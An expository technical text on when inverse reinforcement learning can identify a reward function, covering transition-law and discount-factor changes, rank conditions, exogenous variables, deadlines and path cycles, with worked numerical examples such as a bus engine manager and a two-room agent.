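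The example also shows that the theorem assumes rewards can be arbitrarily large. When the transition laws are close, a large disagreement requires enormous rewards that almost cancel. If the observer knew that every reward lay between −M and M, moving one percentage point of probability from one next state to another could change an expected reward by at most 0.02M. Such a bound would help with small mismatches, such as the case Skalse and colleagues mention of learning in a simulator whose dynamics differ slightly from reality. It would help little with a change as large as swapping two doors.

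Skalse and Abate expressed the result as a distance between rewards, called STARC (standardised reward comparison). To compute it for a chosen environment, they first remove the differences that come from shaping and S′-redistribution, then scale each reward to length 1 and take half the Euclidean distance between the two. The distance is 0 when the two rewards rank all policies identically in that environment, and 1, the maximum, when they rank them in opposite order (leaving aside rewards under which all policies are equally good). The worst loss that an agent can suffer by optimizing one reward when the other is true is at least one constant times this distance and at most another constant times it.

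In the environment where the observer watched a soft-optimal expert, all rewards that fit the behavior are at distance 0 from each other. Under any other transition law, even one that differs for a single state and action, some pairs of these rewards are at distance 1 or arbitrarily close to 1. This second result holds whatever behavior the observer saw, and also when the expert is strictly optimal or Boltzmann-rational. A Boltzmann-rational expert's action probabilities follow the same exponential formula as a soft-optimal expert's, but with the action values of a strictly optimal policy.

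This happens because some reward R† affects the ranking of policies under the new law but not under the old one. Adding αR† to a fitting reward gives another fitting reward for every number α. When α is very large, positive or negative, αR† dominates the sum, so the two extremes rank policies in nearly opposite ways. In the two-room example, R† could be 1 for reaching R by the left button, which never happens with the original doors. After the swap, A + αR† gives α for the left button and 9 for the right, so the ranking of policies reverses as α passes 9.

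Skalse and Abate also describe a case in which both laws are ordinary. An agent moves on a grid whose edges wrap around. In the first environment the floor is slippery, so a step to the right goes straight right, diagonally up-right or diagonally down-right with equal probability, and the other directions behave likewise. In the second environment every step goes where the agent intends. One reward gives 1 for any move that ends further right and −1 for any that ends further left. Another gives −1 for a straight move right and 2 for a diagonal one, with the signs reversed for moves to the left. On the slippery floor, both rewards average 1 for stepping right, −1 for stepping left and 0 for stepping up or down. In the second environment, the agent moves right under the first reward and left under the second.

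A corresponding theorem holds for discount factors. If the discount factor changes at all, the rewards that fit the behavior again include pairs at or arbitrarily near the maximum distance, unless the agent's actions never influence the next state. In that case, the agent never has to weigh a reward now against one later, so the discount factor cannot affect its behavior.

### Which changes and restrictions are safe

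If the observer knows the agent's policy in every state, the inferred reward still applies when the agent starts somewhere else, because the best action in a state does not depend on how the agent got there. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* therefore calls a guarantee of transfer to new starting distributions trivial, but finds that transfer to arbitrary transition laws or discount factors cannot be guaranteed.

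If the reward can depend only on the state and action, S′-redistribution is impossible, and the proof that the reward is unconstrained wherever the law has changed no longer applies. Skalse and colleagues note that their theorem depends on letting the reward vary with the next state. But the restriction still allows folded shaping, which alone made every prediction possible in the two-room example. The restriction is justified only if the true reward has this form. A reward for being in L, whether the agent presses a button or waits there, has this form, but a reward for arriving in L does not.

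These theorems concern the worst reward that fits, not how often a learning method will choose a bad one. Skalse and Abate suggest that the learned reward may be close to the true one with high probability if true rewards tend to be simple or sparse and the method looks for rewards of that kind. They mention rewards that are nonzero for only a single transition, no two of which differ by shaping alone. In the two-room example, though, A rewards only waiting in L, and B rewards only going from S to L by the left button. Each has a single nonzero entry, so a preference for sparse rewards gives no reason to choose one over the other.

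## Recovering the reward from two or more transition laws

Suppose an observer records the soft-optimal bus manager's choices while the supplier provides new engines, and keeps recording after the supplier switches to refurbished ones, half of which are worn by the following month. The manager's costs stay the same, but his behavior changes. With λ = 1 and γ = 0.9, his choice frequencies are as follows.

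| State | Action | New engines | Refurbished engines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | Keep | 85.6% | 90.9% |
| Fresh | Replace | 14.4% | 9.1% |
| Worn | Keep | 44.7% | 57.6% |
| Worn | Replace | 55.3% | 42.4% |

Many rewards fit the first column of frequencies, but most of them do not fit the second. Under the reward with free repairs, for example, the manager would replace 61% of worn engines after the switch. Under the reward λ log π, he would continue to replace 55% of them. Only the actual reward, up to a constant, fits both columns, and the observer can find it by solving linear equations.

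### Two formulas for one reward

The single-environment theorem gives a formula for the reward in each environment. Write π₁, T₁, γ₁ and v₁ for the policy, transition law, discount factor and value function in the first environment, and π₂, T₂, γ₂ and v₂ for those in the second. If the reward is the same in both, then

r(s,a) = λ log π₁(a|s) + v₁(s) − γ₁ E₁[v₁(s′)] = λ log π₂(a|s) + v₂(s) − γ₂ E₂[v₂(s′)],

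where E₁ and E₂ are expectations under T₁ and T₂. Moving the unknown values to the left gives

v₁(s) − γ₁ E₁[v₁(s′)] − v₂(s) + γ₂ E₂[v₂(s′)] = λ log(π₂(a|s)/π₁(a|s)).

The reward has canceled, and the observer knows everything except v₁ and v₂. Each state-action pair gives one equation, so there are |S||A| linear equations in 2|S| unknowns. Once the observer has v₁, the formula for the first environment gives the reward.

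For the bus manager, let D₁ and D₂ be the amounts by which a fresh engine is worth more than a worn one in the two environments. Keeping an engine leads to a worn one in both, so comparing the rewards for keeping a fresh engine and keeping a worn one gives

0.651 + D₁ = 0.457 + D₂.

Here 0.651 is log(0.856/0.447), and 0.457 comes from the refurbished engines in the same way. Comparing keeping with replacing when the engine is fresh gives

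1.786 + 0.9 D₁ = 2.306 + 0.45 D₂.

The coefficient of D₂ is half that of D₁ because a refurbished engine is fresh only half the time. The solution is D₁ ≈ 1.35 and D₂ ≈ 1.54. With these values, each side of the first equation equals 2, the monthly cost of repairs, and each side of the second equals 3, the cost of replacing a fresh engine. The same comparison for worn engines shows that replacing one costs 1 more than repairing it. The observer has recovered the reward except for a constant added everywhere.

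### The value-distinguishing and rank conditions

Two environments do not always suffice. If they are identical, for example, the second adds nothing. Cao and colleagues stated a condition for success. They call two environments value-distinguishing if the equation

w₁(s) − γ₁ E₁[w₁(s′)] = w₂(s) − γ₂ E₂[w₂(s′)] for all s and a

holds only when at least one of the functions w₁ and w₂ is constant. Each side is a change to the reward that leaves behavior unchanged in one of the environments. The condition therefore requires that no change except a constant be invisible in both.

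The equation always has constant solutions. If w₁ equals c in every state, the left side is (1 − γ₁)c, and the right side has the same value when w₂ equals c(1 − γ₁)/(1 − γ₂) in every state. These solutions reflect the usual freedom to add a constant to the reward.

The definition refers to all possible functions, so it is awkward to check directly. In *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Paul Rolland and colleagues turned it into a computation. For each action a, let T₁ₐ and T₂ₐ be the matrices of transition probabilities in the two environments. Place I − γ₁T₁ₐ and I − γ₂T₂ₐ side by side, and stack the resulting blocks for all the actions. The reward is identified up to a constant if and only if

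rank = 2|S| − 1.

The rank is the number of independent equations. The matrix has 2|S| columns, one for each unknown value, and the constant solutions always form a one-dimensional space, so the rank is at most 2|S| − 1. If the rank equals this maximum, the constants are the only solutions, and the reward is determined up to a constant. If the rank is lower, some non-constant w₁ also satisfies the equations, and adding w₁(s) − γ₁ E₁[w₁(s′)] to the reward changes it by more than a constant without affecting either policy. The condition is therefore necessary as well as sufficient.

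*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes the same result geometrically. The rewards that fit one expert form a flat space of |S| dimensions that contains the true reward. The rewards that fit two experts form the intersection of two such spaces. The rank condition holds when this intersection is a line, so that the remaining rewards differ only by a constant.

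The matrix contains transition probabilities and discount factors but no policies. An observer can therefore check, before watching anyone act, whether two environments would identify the reward. The condition also stays the same when the expert uses a regularizer other than entropy, because the regularizer affects only the right-hand side of the equations.

### The recovery procedure

In practice, the observer proceeds as follows.

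1. Estimate the expert's policy and the transition law in each environment.
2. Build the matrix and compute its rank. If the rank is below 2|S| − 1, these environments cannot identify the reward up to a constant.
3. Calculate λ log(π₂(a|s)/π₁(a|s)) for every state and action.
4. Set one of the unknown values to zero, which removes the free constant, and solve the equations for the other values by least squares.
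5. Insert v₁ and π₁ into the single-environment formula to obtain the reward. Using v₂ and π₂ should give the same reward.

The pseudocode that Rolland and colleagues published contains two errors. It reverses the sign of the value terms in the last step. It also inverts a matrix that has no inverse when the rank is 2|S| − 1, so step 4 needs either a fixed value, as above, or a pseudo-inverse.

With three environments, the matrix has 3|S| columns. One set of rows equates the first environment's formula with the second's, and another equates the first with the third's. The reward is identified up to a constant if and only if the matrix has rank 3|S| − 1. For K environments, the required rank is K|S| − 1.

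### The two rooms

In the two-room example, an agent in S presses a button that leads to L or R and then waits there forever. The log-odds of pressing left were 9 with the original doors and −9 after the swap. Let x be the reward for pressing left minus the reward for pressing right, and let y be the reward for a step of waiting in L minus that for a step in R. Seen from S, waiting forever in L rather than R is worth 9y, so the two observations give

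x + 9y = 9 and x − 9y = −9.

The solution is x = 0 and y = 1. The agent doesn't care which button it presses and wants to be in L. This agrees with reward A and rules out reward B, for which x = 9 and y = 0. Swapping the doors distinguishes the two rewards because it reverses the contribution of the rooms but doesn't change that of the buttons.

But the rank of the matrix is 4, and the condition requires 2·3 − 1 = 5. Besides the constant, one part of the reward remains undetermined, a bonus for being in S whichever button the agent presses. The agent always spends exactly one step in S, so this bonus cannot affect its choice in either environment. No other pair of door arrangements could raise the rank above 4, because the four combinations of state and action give only four equations.

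A third environment removes the freedom. Suppose the doors are in their original positions but the only action in L now takes the agent back to S. The three environments give a matrix of rank 8 = 3·3 − 1, so they identify the reward up to a constant.

Under reward A, the log-odds of pressing left in the third environment are 4.77, so the agent presses right about once in 119 trials. Setting the reward in R to zero makes the value of R zero too, so the log-odds equal 0.9 V(L) and V(L) = 5.30. Since a step in L pays 1 and leads back to S, V(L) = 1 + 0.9 V(S), which gives V(S) = 4.78. If b is the bonus for being in S, the value of S is also b + log(exp(4.77) + 1) = b + 4.78, so b = 0. A bonus of 1 would have raised the log-odds to 9.0, and a penalty of 1 would have lowered them to 1.4, because the agent can choose how often to visit S in this environment.

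### Testing whether the reward is the same

In a single environment, every policy that gives all actions positive probability fits some reward, but there may be no reward that fits the policies from two environments. Cao and colleagues show that if two environments are value-distinguishing, a reward that fits both policies either does not exist or is unique up to a constant.

How demanding the test is follows from counting. Two policies contain 2|S|(|A| − 1) independent numbers. A reward, leaving aside the constant, contains |S||A| − 1. When the rank condition holds, different rewards give different pairs of policies, so the pairs that share a reward satisfy

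2|S|(|A| − 1) − (|S||A| − 1) = |S|(|A| − 2) + 1

independent constraints. Two unrelated policies would almost certainly violate them. With 18 states and 5 actions there are 55 constraints, and with 100 states and 4 actions there are 201.

With two states and two actions, the bus manager's behavior must satisfy one constraint for a single reward to explain it in both environments. An engine's condition next month depends on whether he replaces it, but not on its present condition. The log-odds of keeping a fresh engine minus the log-odds of keeping a worn one therefore depend only on immediate rewards, and this difference must be the same in both environments. It is 1.786 − (−0.214) = 2 with new engines and 2.306 − 0.306 = 2 with refurbished ones. If he had replaced 60% of worn refurbished engines and still 9.1% of fresh ones, the difference for refurbished engines would have been 2.7, and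 no single reward could have explained his behavior in both environments.

The two-room example provides no such test with two door arrangements, because the observer solves for x and y from only two log-odds. Any pair of observations therefore fits some reward.

A failed test shows that at least one assumption is false, but it doesn't identify which one. The reward may have changed between the environments, the expert may not be soft-optimal, λ may differ, or the observer may have the wrong transition law. With limited records, the observer must also allow for sampling error, because estimated frequencies will not satisfy the constraints exactly.

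An agent that repeats its old behavior in the second environment always passes, because if π₁ = π₂, the right-hand side of every equation is zero. Constant value functions then solve the system, so the recovered reward is λ log π plus a constant. An observer using this procedure would conclude that a manager acting out of habit is indifferent to the future.

### Numerical experiments and estimated transition laws

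Rolland and colleagues tested the rank condition on randomly generated problems with 18 states and 5 actions. In all 100 draws, the rank was 2·18 − 1 = 35, and the procedure recovered the reward up to a constant. Random transition laws are a favorable case, because two of them are unlikely to share any structure that would make part of the reward unrecoverable.

In their more structured gridworld example, an agent moves up, down, left or right on a 10 × 10 grid. With probability 1 − α it moves in the chosen direction, or stays put if that would take it off the grid, and with probability α it moves to a random neighboring square. The true reward combines a value for each square with penalties of 30 for moving right, 20 for moving down and 10 for moving left. The two environments differ only in the noise level α, which is 0.4 in one and 0.2 in the other, and both have γ = 0.9. The rank condition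 holds here too, and the procedure again recovered the reward up to a constant. In a further test, the true reward depended only on the square, and the procedure recovered it without that information as an input.

It may seem surprising that a change in noise is enough, since each action still aims at the same square. Suppose that w₁ and w₂ satisfy the equation in the value-distinguishing condition. Subtracting the equation for one action from that for another in the same state removes everything that does not depend on the action. What remains says that 0.6w₁ − 0.8w₂ has the same value at the two squares where the actions aim. Chains of such comparisons connect the whole grid, so w₂ = 0.75w₁ plus a constant. Substituting this into the equation cancels the intended moves and leaves

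w₁(s) = 0.9 × (average of w₁ over the neighbors of s) + constant.

Only a constant function satisfies this, because the factor 0.9 is below 1. The same argument works for any two different noise levels below 1.

These experiments used exact transition laws and policies. Estimated transition laws make the rank unreliable, because tiny errors can raise it. For example, two separate estimates of the same environment will usually differ slightly, so the estimated matrix may pass the rank test even though the true one fails.

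Rolland and colleagues therefore look at the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it responds to changes in the unknowns in different directions. The smallest is zero because of the constants. If every estimated transition matrix is within ε of the true one in spectral norm, the true matrix satisfies the rank condition provided that the second-smallest singular value of the estimated matrix exceeds

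ε √(2|A|) max(γ₁, γ₂).

With 4 actions and γ = 0.9, the threshold is about 2.5ε. Halving ε takes roughly four times as many samples.

Even when the true matrix passes, step 4 of the procedure magnifies errors in the estimated policies if the second-smallest singular value is small. Cao and colleagues suggest measuring this sensitivity by the ratio of the largest singular value to the second smallest.

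*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives an example in which the rank condition holds, but a realistic amount of data might not distinguish the expert's reward from its exact opposite. The expert has two actions and earns 1 whenever it is in state 1 and 0 in state 0. In the first environment, its actions do not affect the next state. In the second, they affect it in only one state, where one action raises the probability of moving to state 0 by β. The rank condition holds for every β above zero, and exact policies would distinguish the two rewards. But when β is small, the expert acts almost randomly in both environments, and the opposite reward fits nearly as well. In a third environment, where the agent can choose whether to stay in state 1, an agent trained on the opposite reward tends to leave it.

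### Variables the agent cannot influence

In some problems, no number of environments can identify the whole reward. Suppose the bus manager's state also includes the price of diesel, which he can observe but not influence. His reward might include a bonus of 5, or of 5,000, for every month when the price is low. He would receive it whatever he did with the engines, so its size cannot be inferred from his choices.

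Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen (2018), in *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, define such variables precisely. Split the state into two parts, e and x. The part x is exogenous if

P(e′,x′|e,x,a) = P(x′|x) P(e′|e,x,a),

so that its next value depends only on its current one. The variable may still affect the rest of the state. Diesel prices could influence how much the buses run, for instance, and so how quickly engines wear.

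If part of the reward depends only on x, the value function is the sum of two terms. One is the expected total of that part, which is the same under every policy, and the other contains everything the agent can affect. Dietterich and colleagues use this to speed up reinforcement learning. In one example, a controller sets the parameters of a cellular network and is penalized for each user with low bandwidth. Much of the penalty depends on news, special events and traffic accidents. Removing a purely exogenous part of the reward makes the effect of the controller's actions easier to measure, and any policy optimal for the remaining reward is also optimal for the full reward.

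For an observer trying to infer the reward, the same fact is an obstacle. Add any function c(x) to the reward, and let g(x) be the expected discounted total of these additions starting from x:

g(x) = c(x) + γ E[g(x′)].

In any given state, this raises all action values by the same g(x), so a soft-optimal expert's choice probabilities stay the same. In another environment, x may evolve differently and g may change, but g(x) is still the same for all actions. Rolland and colleagues conclude that an exogenous variable makes it impossible to identify the reward up to a constant, however many experts the observer watches. If x has m possible values, the observer can never determine m − 1 of the numbers in the reward, in addition to the usual constant.

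This gap does not affect predictions as long as the agent cannot control the variable. It would matter if the company began to negotiate its own diesel prices, because the manager would then have to weigh a lower price against other costs.

Rolland and colleagues illustrate the problem with a standard economic model of a firm that decides each period how much to invest. The state consists of the firm's capital and its productivity. Investment and depreciation determine next period's capital, while productivity follows a random process that the firm cannot influence. Capital and productivity each have 20 levels, which gives 400 states, and the firm chooses among 20 investment rates. The two environments differ only in the standard deviation of the random shocks to productivity, which is 0.02 in one and 0.04 in the other.

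Identification up to a constant would require a rank of 2·400 − 1 = 799, but the rank is 552, which leaves 248 dimensions of the 800 unknown values undetermined. Productivity, the exogenous variable, has 20 values and so accounts for only 20 of these dimensions, counting the constant. Much of the remaining ambiguity comes from the choice of environments. Capital evolves identically in both, so shaping the reward with any function of capital alone doesn't change behavior in either. Observing firms with different depreciation rates could reduce this part of the ambiguity, but the 20 dimensions due to productivity would remain.

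### Known reward features

An observer who knows more about the form of the reward can close the gap. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of d known features,

r(s,a) = w₁f₁(s,a) + … + w_d f_d(s,a),

with unknown weights. The observer now has to find only d numbers, and must rule out only those changes to the reward that a change of weights can produce. A bonus for low diesel prices is no longer a problem if no combination of the features equals it.

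Rolland and colleagues extend the rank condition to rewards that are a weighted sum of d features. They add d columns to the matrix, one for each weight, and |S||A| rows that set the reward from the first environment's formula equal to the weighted sum. The features must be linearly independent, since otherwise different weights could give the same reward. If some combination of the features is constant, the reward is identified up to a constant exactly when the rank is 2|S| + d − 1. If no combination is constant, a rank of 2|S| + d identifies the reward completely.

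In the investment model, the true reward is a sum of three features:

| Feature | Weight | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 1 | Revenue from sales |
| Capital after depreciation | 1 | What the firm could sell its existing capital for |
| Investment | −1 | What the firm pays for new capital |

With these features, the same two environments that gave a rank of 552 give a rank of 803 = 2·400 + 3, the highest possible, so the reward is identified exactly. None of the invisible changes to the reward, including functions of productivity alone, can be written as a combination of the three features. The recovered weights are also easy to interpret, whereas a general reward in this model is a list of 8,000 numbers.

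The procedure's success depends on choosing the right features. If the firm's managers also cared about something outside the list, such as their reputation in good times and bad, the procedure would either find no weights that fit or attribute the effect to output, capital and investment. As with any pair of environments, the extra equations provide a partial check. Here there are 16,000 equations for 803 unknowns, so an error in the features that affects behavior will usually leave some equations unsatisfied. The equations cannot reveal a missing reward that depends only on productivity, because such a reward never affects the firm's choices.

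Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) still assume known features in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which studies how to learn a reward from as few demonstrations as possible. In their account, each environment reveals certain combinations of the weights, which form its identifiable subspace. An observer with several environments can determine every combination in the sum of these subspaces, including some that no single environment reveals. For example, if one environment reveals only w₁ + w₂ and another only w₁ − w₂, together they determine both weights. The two-room equations have the same form, with x + 9y from one arrangement of the doors and x − 9y from the other.

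## Varying the discount factor or the horizon

A higher discount factor gives future states more weight in an action's value. It doesn't change the weight of the immediate reward or, unlike a new transition law, where actions lead. Comparing experts who have the same reward but different discount factors can therefore separate the immediate reward from the value of future states.

In the two-room example, let x again be the left button's advantage over the right in immediate reward, and y the advantage of a step in L over a step in R. Waiting forever in L rather than R is worth y/(1 − γ), starting one step after the choice, so the log-odds of pressing left are

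x + (γ/(1 − γ)) y.

The weight on y is 9 when γ = 0.9 and 1 when γ = 0.5. The expert with reward A has log-odds of 9 and 1 in the two cases, which gives

x + 9y = 9 and x + y = 1.

Subtracting one equation from the other gives 8y = 8, so y = 1 and x = 0. Swapping the doors gave the same values, and once again, a bonus for being in S remains undetermined.

Any two different discount factors give a solution, but similar ones magnify errors in the log-odds. With γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.5, an error of 0.1 in the second log-odds shifts the estimate of x by 0.11. With γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.89, the weights are 9 and 8.09, and the same error shifts the estimate by 0.99.

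A strictly optimal expert with reward A presses left at both discount factors, as it would under reward B, so the second observation does not help distinguish A from B. It rules out only rewards that would have made the expert switch buttons, such as the shaped version of A that gives −9 for pressing left and 2 for each step in L. A strictly optimal expert reveals more if it does switch. For example, if it is indifferent at γ = 0.75, where the weight is 3, then x = −3y, which fixes the ratio of x to y but not their scale.

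### The condition for two discount factors

When only the discount factor varies, the general rank condition becomes simpler. In *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland and colleagues take one action a₁ as a reference, subtract every other action's transition matrix from T_{a₁}, and stack the differences. Two different discount factors identify the reward up to a constant if and only if the stacked matrix has rank |S| − 1. This condition doesn't depend on the discount factors, so if one pair identifies the reward up to a constant, every other pair does too.

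To see why, suppose some change to the reward is invisible at both γ₁ and γ₂. Then there are functions w₁ and w₂ with w₁ − γ₁T_a w₁ = w₂ − γ₂T_a w₂ for every action a, or

w₁ − w₂ = T_a(γ₁w₁ − γ₂w₂).

The left side does not depend on the action, so the right side cannot either. In every state, all actions therefore lead to the same expected next value of the function u = γ₁w₁ − γ₂w₂. When the stacked matrix has rank |S| − 1, only constant functions have this property. If u equals a constant c, then w₁ − w₂ = c, and since γ₁ and γ₂ differ, w₁ and w₂ must both be constant. If the rank is lower, some non-constant u has the property, and solving the same two equations for w₁ and w₂ gives a change to the reward that leaves both policies unchanged.

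The bus manager's environment meets the condition, because keeping an engine always leads to a worn one and replacing it always leads to a fresh one. With γ = 0.5 and λ = 1, he replaces 44.0% of worn engines and 9.6% of fresh ones, compared with 55.3% and 14.4% when γ = 0.9. Let D₁ and D₂ be the amounts by which a fresh engine is worth more than a worn one to the patient and the impatient manager. The comparisons used earlier for new and refurbished engines now give

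0.651 + D₁ = 0.479 + D₂ and 1.786 + 0.9 D₁ = 2.240 + 0.5 D₂.

The solution is D₁ ≈ 1.35 and D₂ ≈ 1.52, which again yields a repair cost of 2 and a replacement cost of 3.

The condition fails if the state includes an exogenous variable. Less obviously, it also fails on a grid whose edges wrap around, with an even number of squares on each side, colored like a chessboard. Every move changes the color of the agent's square, so the agent receives a bonus for black squares on every second step whatever it does. Rolland and colleagues found that the condition holds on the 10 × 10 grid with walls, and they recovered the reward by varying only the discount factor. The walls allow the condition to hold because an agent that walks into one stays on the same color.

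Cao and colleagues ran a similar test on a random problem with 10 states and 5 actions. They used gradient descent from six random starting points to search for a reward that reproduced the expert's policy, instead of solving the linear equations. With only the policy for γ = 0.95, the search reproduced the policy almost perfectly but returned the wrong reward. When they added the policy for γ = 0.25, every run came close to the true reward, up to a constant, with errors about a tenth as large.

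### Predicting behavior at a third discount factor

An expert's behavior under two discount factors may be enough to predict what it would do under any other discount factor, even if it does not identify the reward. Rolland and colleagues prove that this holds when some action a₀ commutes with every other action a, meaning that taking a₀ and then a leads to the same distribution of states as taking a and then a₀.

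Standing still is the simplest example of such an action. Its transition matrix is the identity, so the equation for an invisible change becomes (1 − γ₁)w₁ = (1 − γ₂)w₂. Substituting this into the equations for the other actions gives w₁ = T_a w₁, so no action changes the expected value of w₁. The undetermined part of the reward is then a bonus for something the agent cannot influence on average, such as which of two unconnected islands it lives on, so the bonus would not affect its choices under any discount factor.

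Without a commuting action, the prediction can fail. Rolland and colleagues give an example with three states and two actions. In each state, both actions are equally likely to lead to state 3, but they differ in how likely they are to lead to states 1 and 2. State 3 is more likely to follow state 1 than to follow state 2, so the agent can influence its visits to state 3 only two steps ahead.

A reward can exploit this delay. For each expected visit to state 3, let it pay 0.45 two steps in advance, charge 1.4 one step in advance, and pay 1 on arrival. Discounted to the first payment, the three amounts add up to

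0.45 − 1.4γ + γ² = (γ − 0.9)(γ − 0.5).

The discounted sum of the three amounts is zero at γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.5, so neither expert's behavior reveals them. At γ = 0.7 the sum is −0.04, and multiplying all three amounts by 1,000 makes it −40. An observer who knows only the first two policies therefore cannot predict the third. Observing the third policy as well would identify the whole reward up to a constant, because the matrix for three discount factors has the full rank of 3·3 − 1 = 8.

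A commuting action is sufficient but not necessary. In a grid with walls and random wind, the moves do not quite commute, since a wall can block two moves in one order but not in the other. Rolland and colleagues found that behavior under two discount factors still predicted the policy at a third.

### Linear dynamics and quadratic rewards

Cao and colleagues also study a continuous problem of the kind Kalman considered in 1964. The state s and the action a are real numbers, the next state is a linear function of both plus normally distributed noise, and the reward is quadratic in s and a. A soft-optimal expert then draws its action from a normal distribution whose mean is a linear function of the state.

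The value function is quadratic too, β₂s² + β₁s + β₀, and one expert's policy leaves all three coefficients free. Suppose a driver corrects a car's position in its lane, so that the next position is s + a plus noise. The changes to the reward that the driver's behavior cannot reveal are, apart from a constant, combinations of two terms:

| Free coefficient | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| β₂ | 0.1s² − 1.8sa − 0.9a² | 0.5s² − sa − 0.5a² |
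| β₁ | 0.1s − 0.9a | 0.5s − 0.5a |

In each row, the second expression is not a multiple of the first. The quadratic coefficients that fit one driver form a line in three-dimensional space, and since the lines for the two drivers are not parallel, they meet at a single point. The same argument then determines the linear coefficients. Cao and colleagues conclude that in this class of problems, two discount factors always identify the reward up to a constant. The result requires that the action shift the average next state. If the action affects only the size of the noise, the agent cannot control its average position, and a reward proportional to s cannot be detected from its behavior at any discount factor.

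### How a deadline helps

An approaching deadline has a similar effect on a single expert. The future matters a great deal when many decisions are left and hardly matters at the last one. If the reward stays the same throughout, the expert's policy changes as time runs out, and each stage provides new equations.

Suppose the bus company will sell its fleet in two months at a price that does not depend on the engines. With λ = 1 and γ = 0.9, the manager behaves as follows.

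| Months left | Fresh engines replaced | Worn engines replaced |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19.2% | 63.7% |
| 1 | 4.7% | 26.9% |

In the last month, only immediate rewards count. The log-odds of keeping an engine are 3 if it is fresh and 1 if it is worn, so replacement costs 3 more than running a fresh engine and 1 more than repairing a worn one. A month earlier, the log-odds of keeping a fresh engine are 1.438. They equal 3 − 0.9D, where D is the extra value of starting the last month with a fresh engine instead of a worn one, so D = 1.735. Under the choice rule, D also equals the repair cost minus log(0.953/0.731), and log(0.953/0.731) = 0.265. The repair cost is therefore 2, and the observer has found the whole reward up to a constant without a second environment.

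With a deadline, potential shaping can change the agent's behavior. Over T decisions, its terms add up to γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), and the agent can influence the final state s_T. This removes the ambiguity from shaping only if the observer knows what the final state is worth to the expert. Otherwise, subtracting Φ from the final reward cancels the term that depends on s_T, and the ambiguity returns. It also returns if the reward may change over time. Cao and colleagues show that for any choice of state values at each time before the deadline, some time-dependent reward fits the policy. They add that estimating the policy is harder than in an endless problem, because the observer needs many separate episodes instead of one long record.

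### Path lengths and cycles

In some environments, the reward cannot be identified however long the horizon is. In *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021) worked out when identification is possible if transitions are deterministic and the reward does not change over time.

Their argument starts from the fact that, without discounting, a soft-optimal expert with λ = 1 and a fixed starting state chooses each complete sequence of decisions with probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward. Comparing how often the expert follows two paths therefore gives the difference between their total rewards. The observer must then work out the rewards of single steps from the totals, which is possible if the paths visit the states in sufficiently different proportions.

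An example by Cao and colleagues has three states. State A leads to B or C, B leads only to A, and C leads only to B. Suppose the reward depends only on the state and the expert makes five decisions, starting in A.

| Path | Visits to A | Visits to B | Visits to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, A, B, A | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| A, B, A, C, B | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| A, C, B, A, C | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The totals of the first two paths differ by r(A) − r(C), and those of the last two by r(B) − r(C). These two differences determine the reward up to a constant.

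If C led back to A instead of B, the agent would be in A at every second step whatever it did. A bonus for being in A would then add the same amount to every path, so the agent's behavior would not reveal it at any horizon. The results differ because the original example has cycles of lengths 2 and 3, while every cycle in the altered one has an even length.

Kim and colleagues' general condition is that the expert can reach every state-action pair from its starting point in exactly the same number of steps, T₀. A horizon of at least 2T₀ then identifies the reward up to a constant. When every pair can be reached from every other, such a T₀ exists if and only if the cycle lengths have no common divisor greater than 1, and without such a T₀ no horizon is long enough. A program can check this divisor condition in time proportional to the number of possible transitions between pairs.

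An action that leaves the state unchanged is a cycle of length 1, so one such action is enough in a connected environment. Kim and colleagues apply this to a neuroscientist who wants to infer a mouse's preferences from its path through a maze with cheese, scents and traps. The maze should let the mouse stay where it is.

The first step of their argument can fail when transitions are random. If the next state is random regardless of the action, an agent that likes one state above all others acts just like an agent with no preferences. Cao and colleagues therefore replace path counts with the expected discounted number of visits to each state before the deadline. They calculate these numbers for each possible sequence of actions and write them as a row of a matrix. If every state is possible at the time of the last decision, the policy and a known final reward identify the reward up to a constant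 exactly when the matrix has rank |S|.

They also say how long a horizon is enough when transitions are deterministic. Let d be the largest number of steps needed to reach any state from the start. If the expert can stay in the starting state, d + 1 decisions suffice, which is two for the bus manager. If two cycles through the starting state have lengths R and R′ with no common divisor above 1, d + RR′ decisions suffice. This gives seven in the three-state example, although five were enough. The same horizons work for random transitions if, in each state, the number of actions with linearly independent next-state probabilities equals the number of possible next states.

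The two-room environment fails these tests because the agent never returns to S. It makes its only real choice at the start, always with the same number of steps left, so episodes of one length provide a single equation. Episodes of different lengths would provide more. The log-odds are x if the episode ends right after the button press, and x + 0.9y if the agent also waits for one step.

### When the discount factor is unknown

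So far, the observer has known each expert's discount factor. If it is unknown, the single-environment theorem applies to every possible value, so each value has rewards that explain the behavior. Behavior in one environment therefore reveals nothing about the discount factor unless the observer restricts the reward. Magnac and Thesmar were among the economists who showed that choices alone do not determine an agent's reward, discount factor and beliefs. Rawat and Rust note that economists often assume a value for the discount factor.

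A second transition law does not always solve the problem. Take the bus manager's choices with new and refurbished engines, and suppose the observer does not know γ. The equations then have a solution for every γ, with

D₁ = 0.194 + 1.04/γ

and a monthly repair cost of 0.651 + D₁. With the correct value, γ = 0.9, the repair cost is 2. An observer who assumed γ = 0.5 would infer a cost of 2.92, because a manager who cares less about the future must dislike repairs more to replace so many engines.

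Partial knowledge of the reward can identify the discount factor. With γ = 0.5, the equations imply that replacing a fresh engine costs 2.92 and replacing a worn one costs 3.85. Suppose the observer knows that the price is the same for both. Since replacement also leads to the same next state, it then has the same action value in both states. The choice rule therefore gives D₁ = log(0.553/0.144) ≈ 1.35, which is consistent only with γ = 0.9.

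Rawat and Rust report a more general result by Jaap Abbring and Øystein Daljord, who showed in 2020 that certain restrictions on the reward identify the discount factor if the agent's beliefs about the transition law are correct. Such results also apply to soft-optimal experts because, as Kang proved, the economists' model produces the same choice probabilities.

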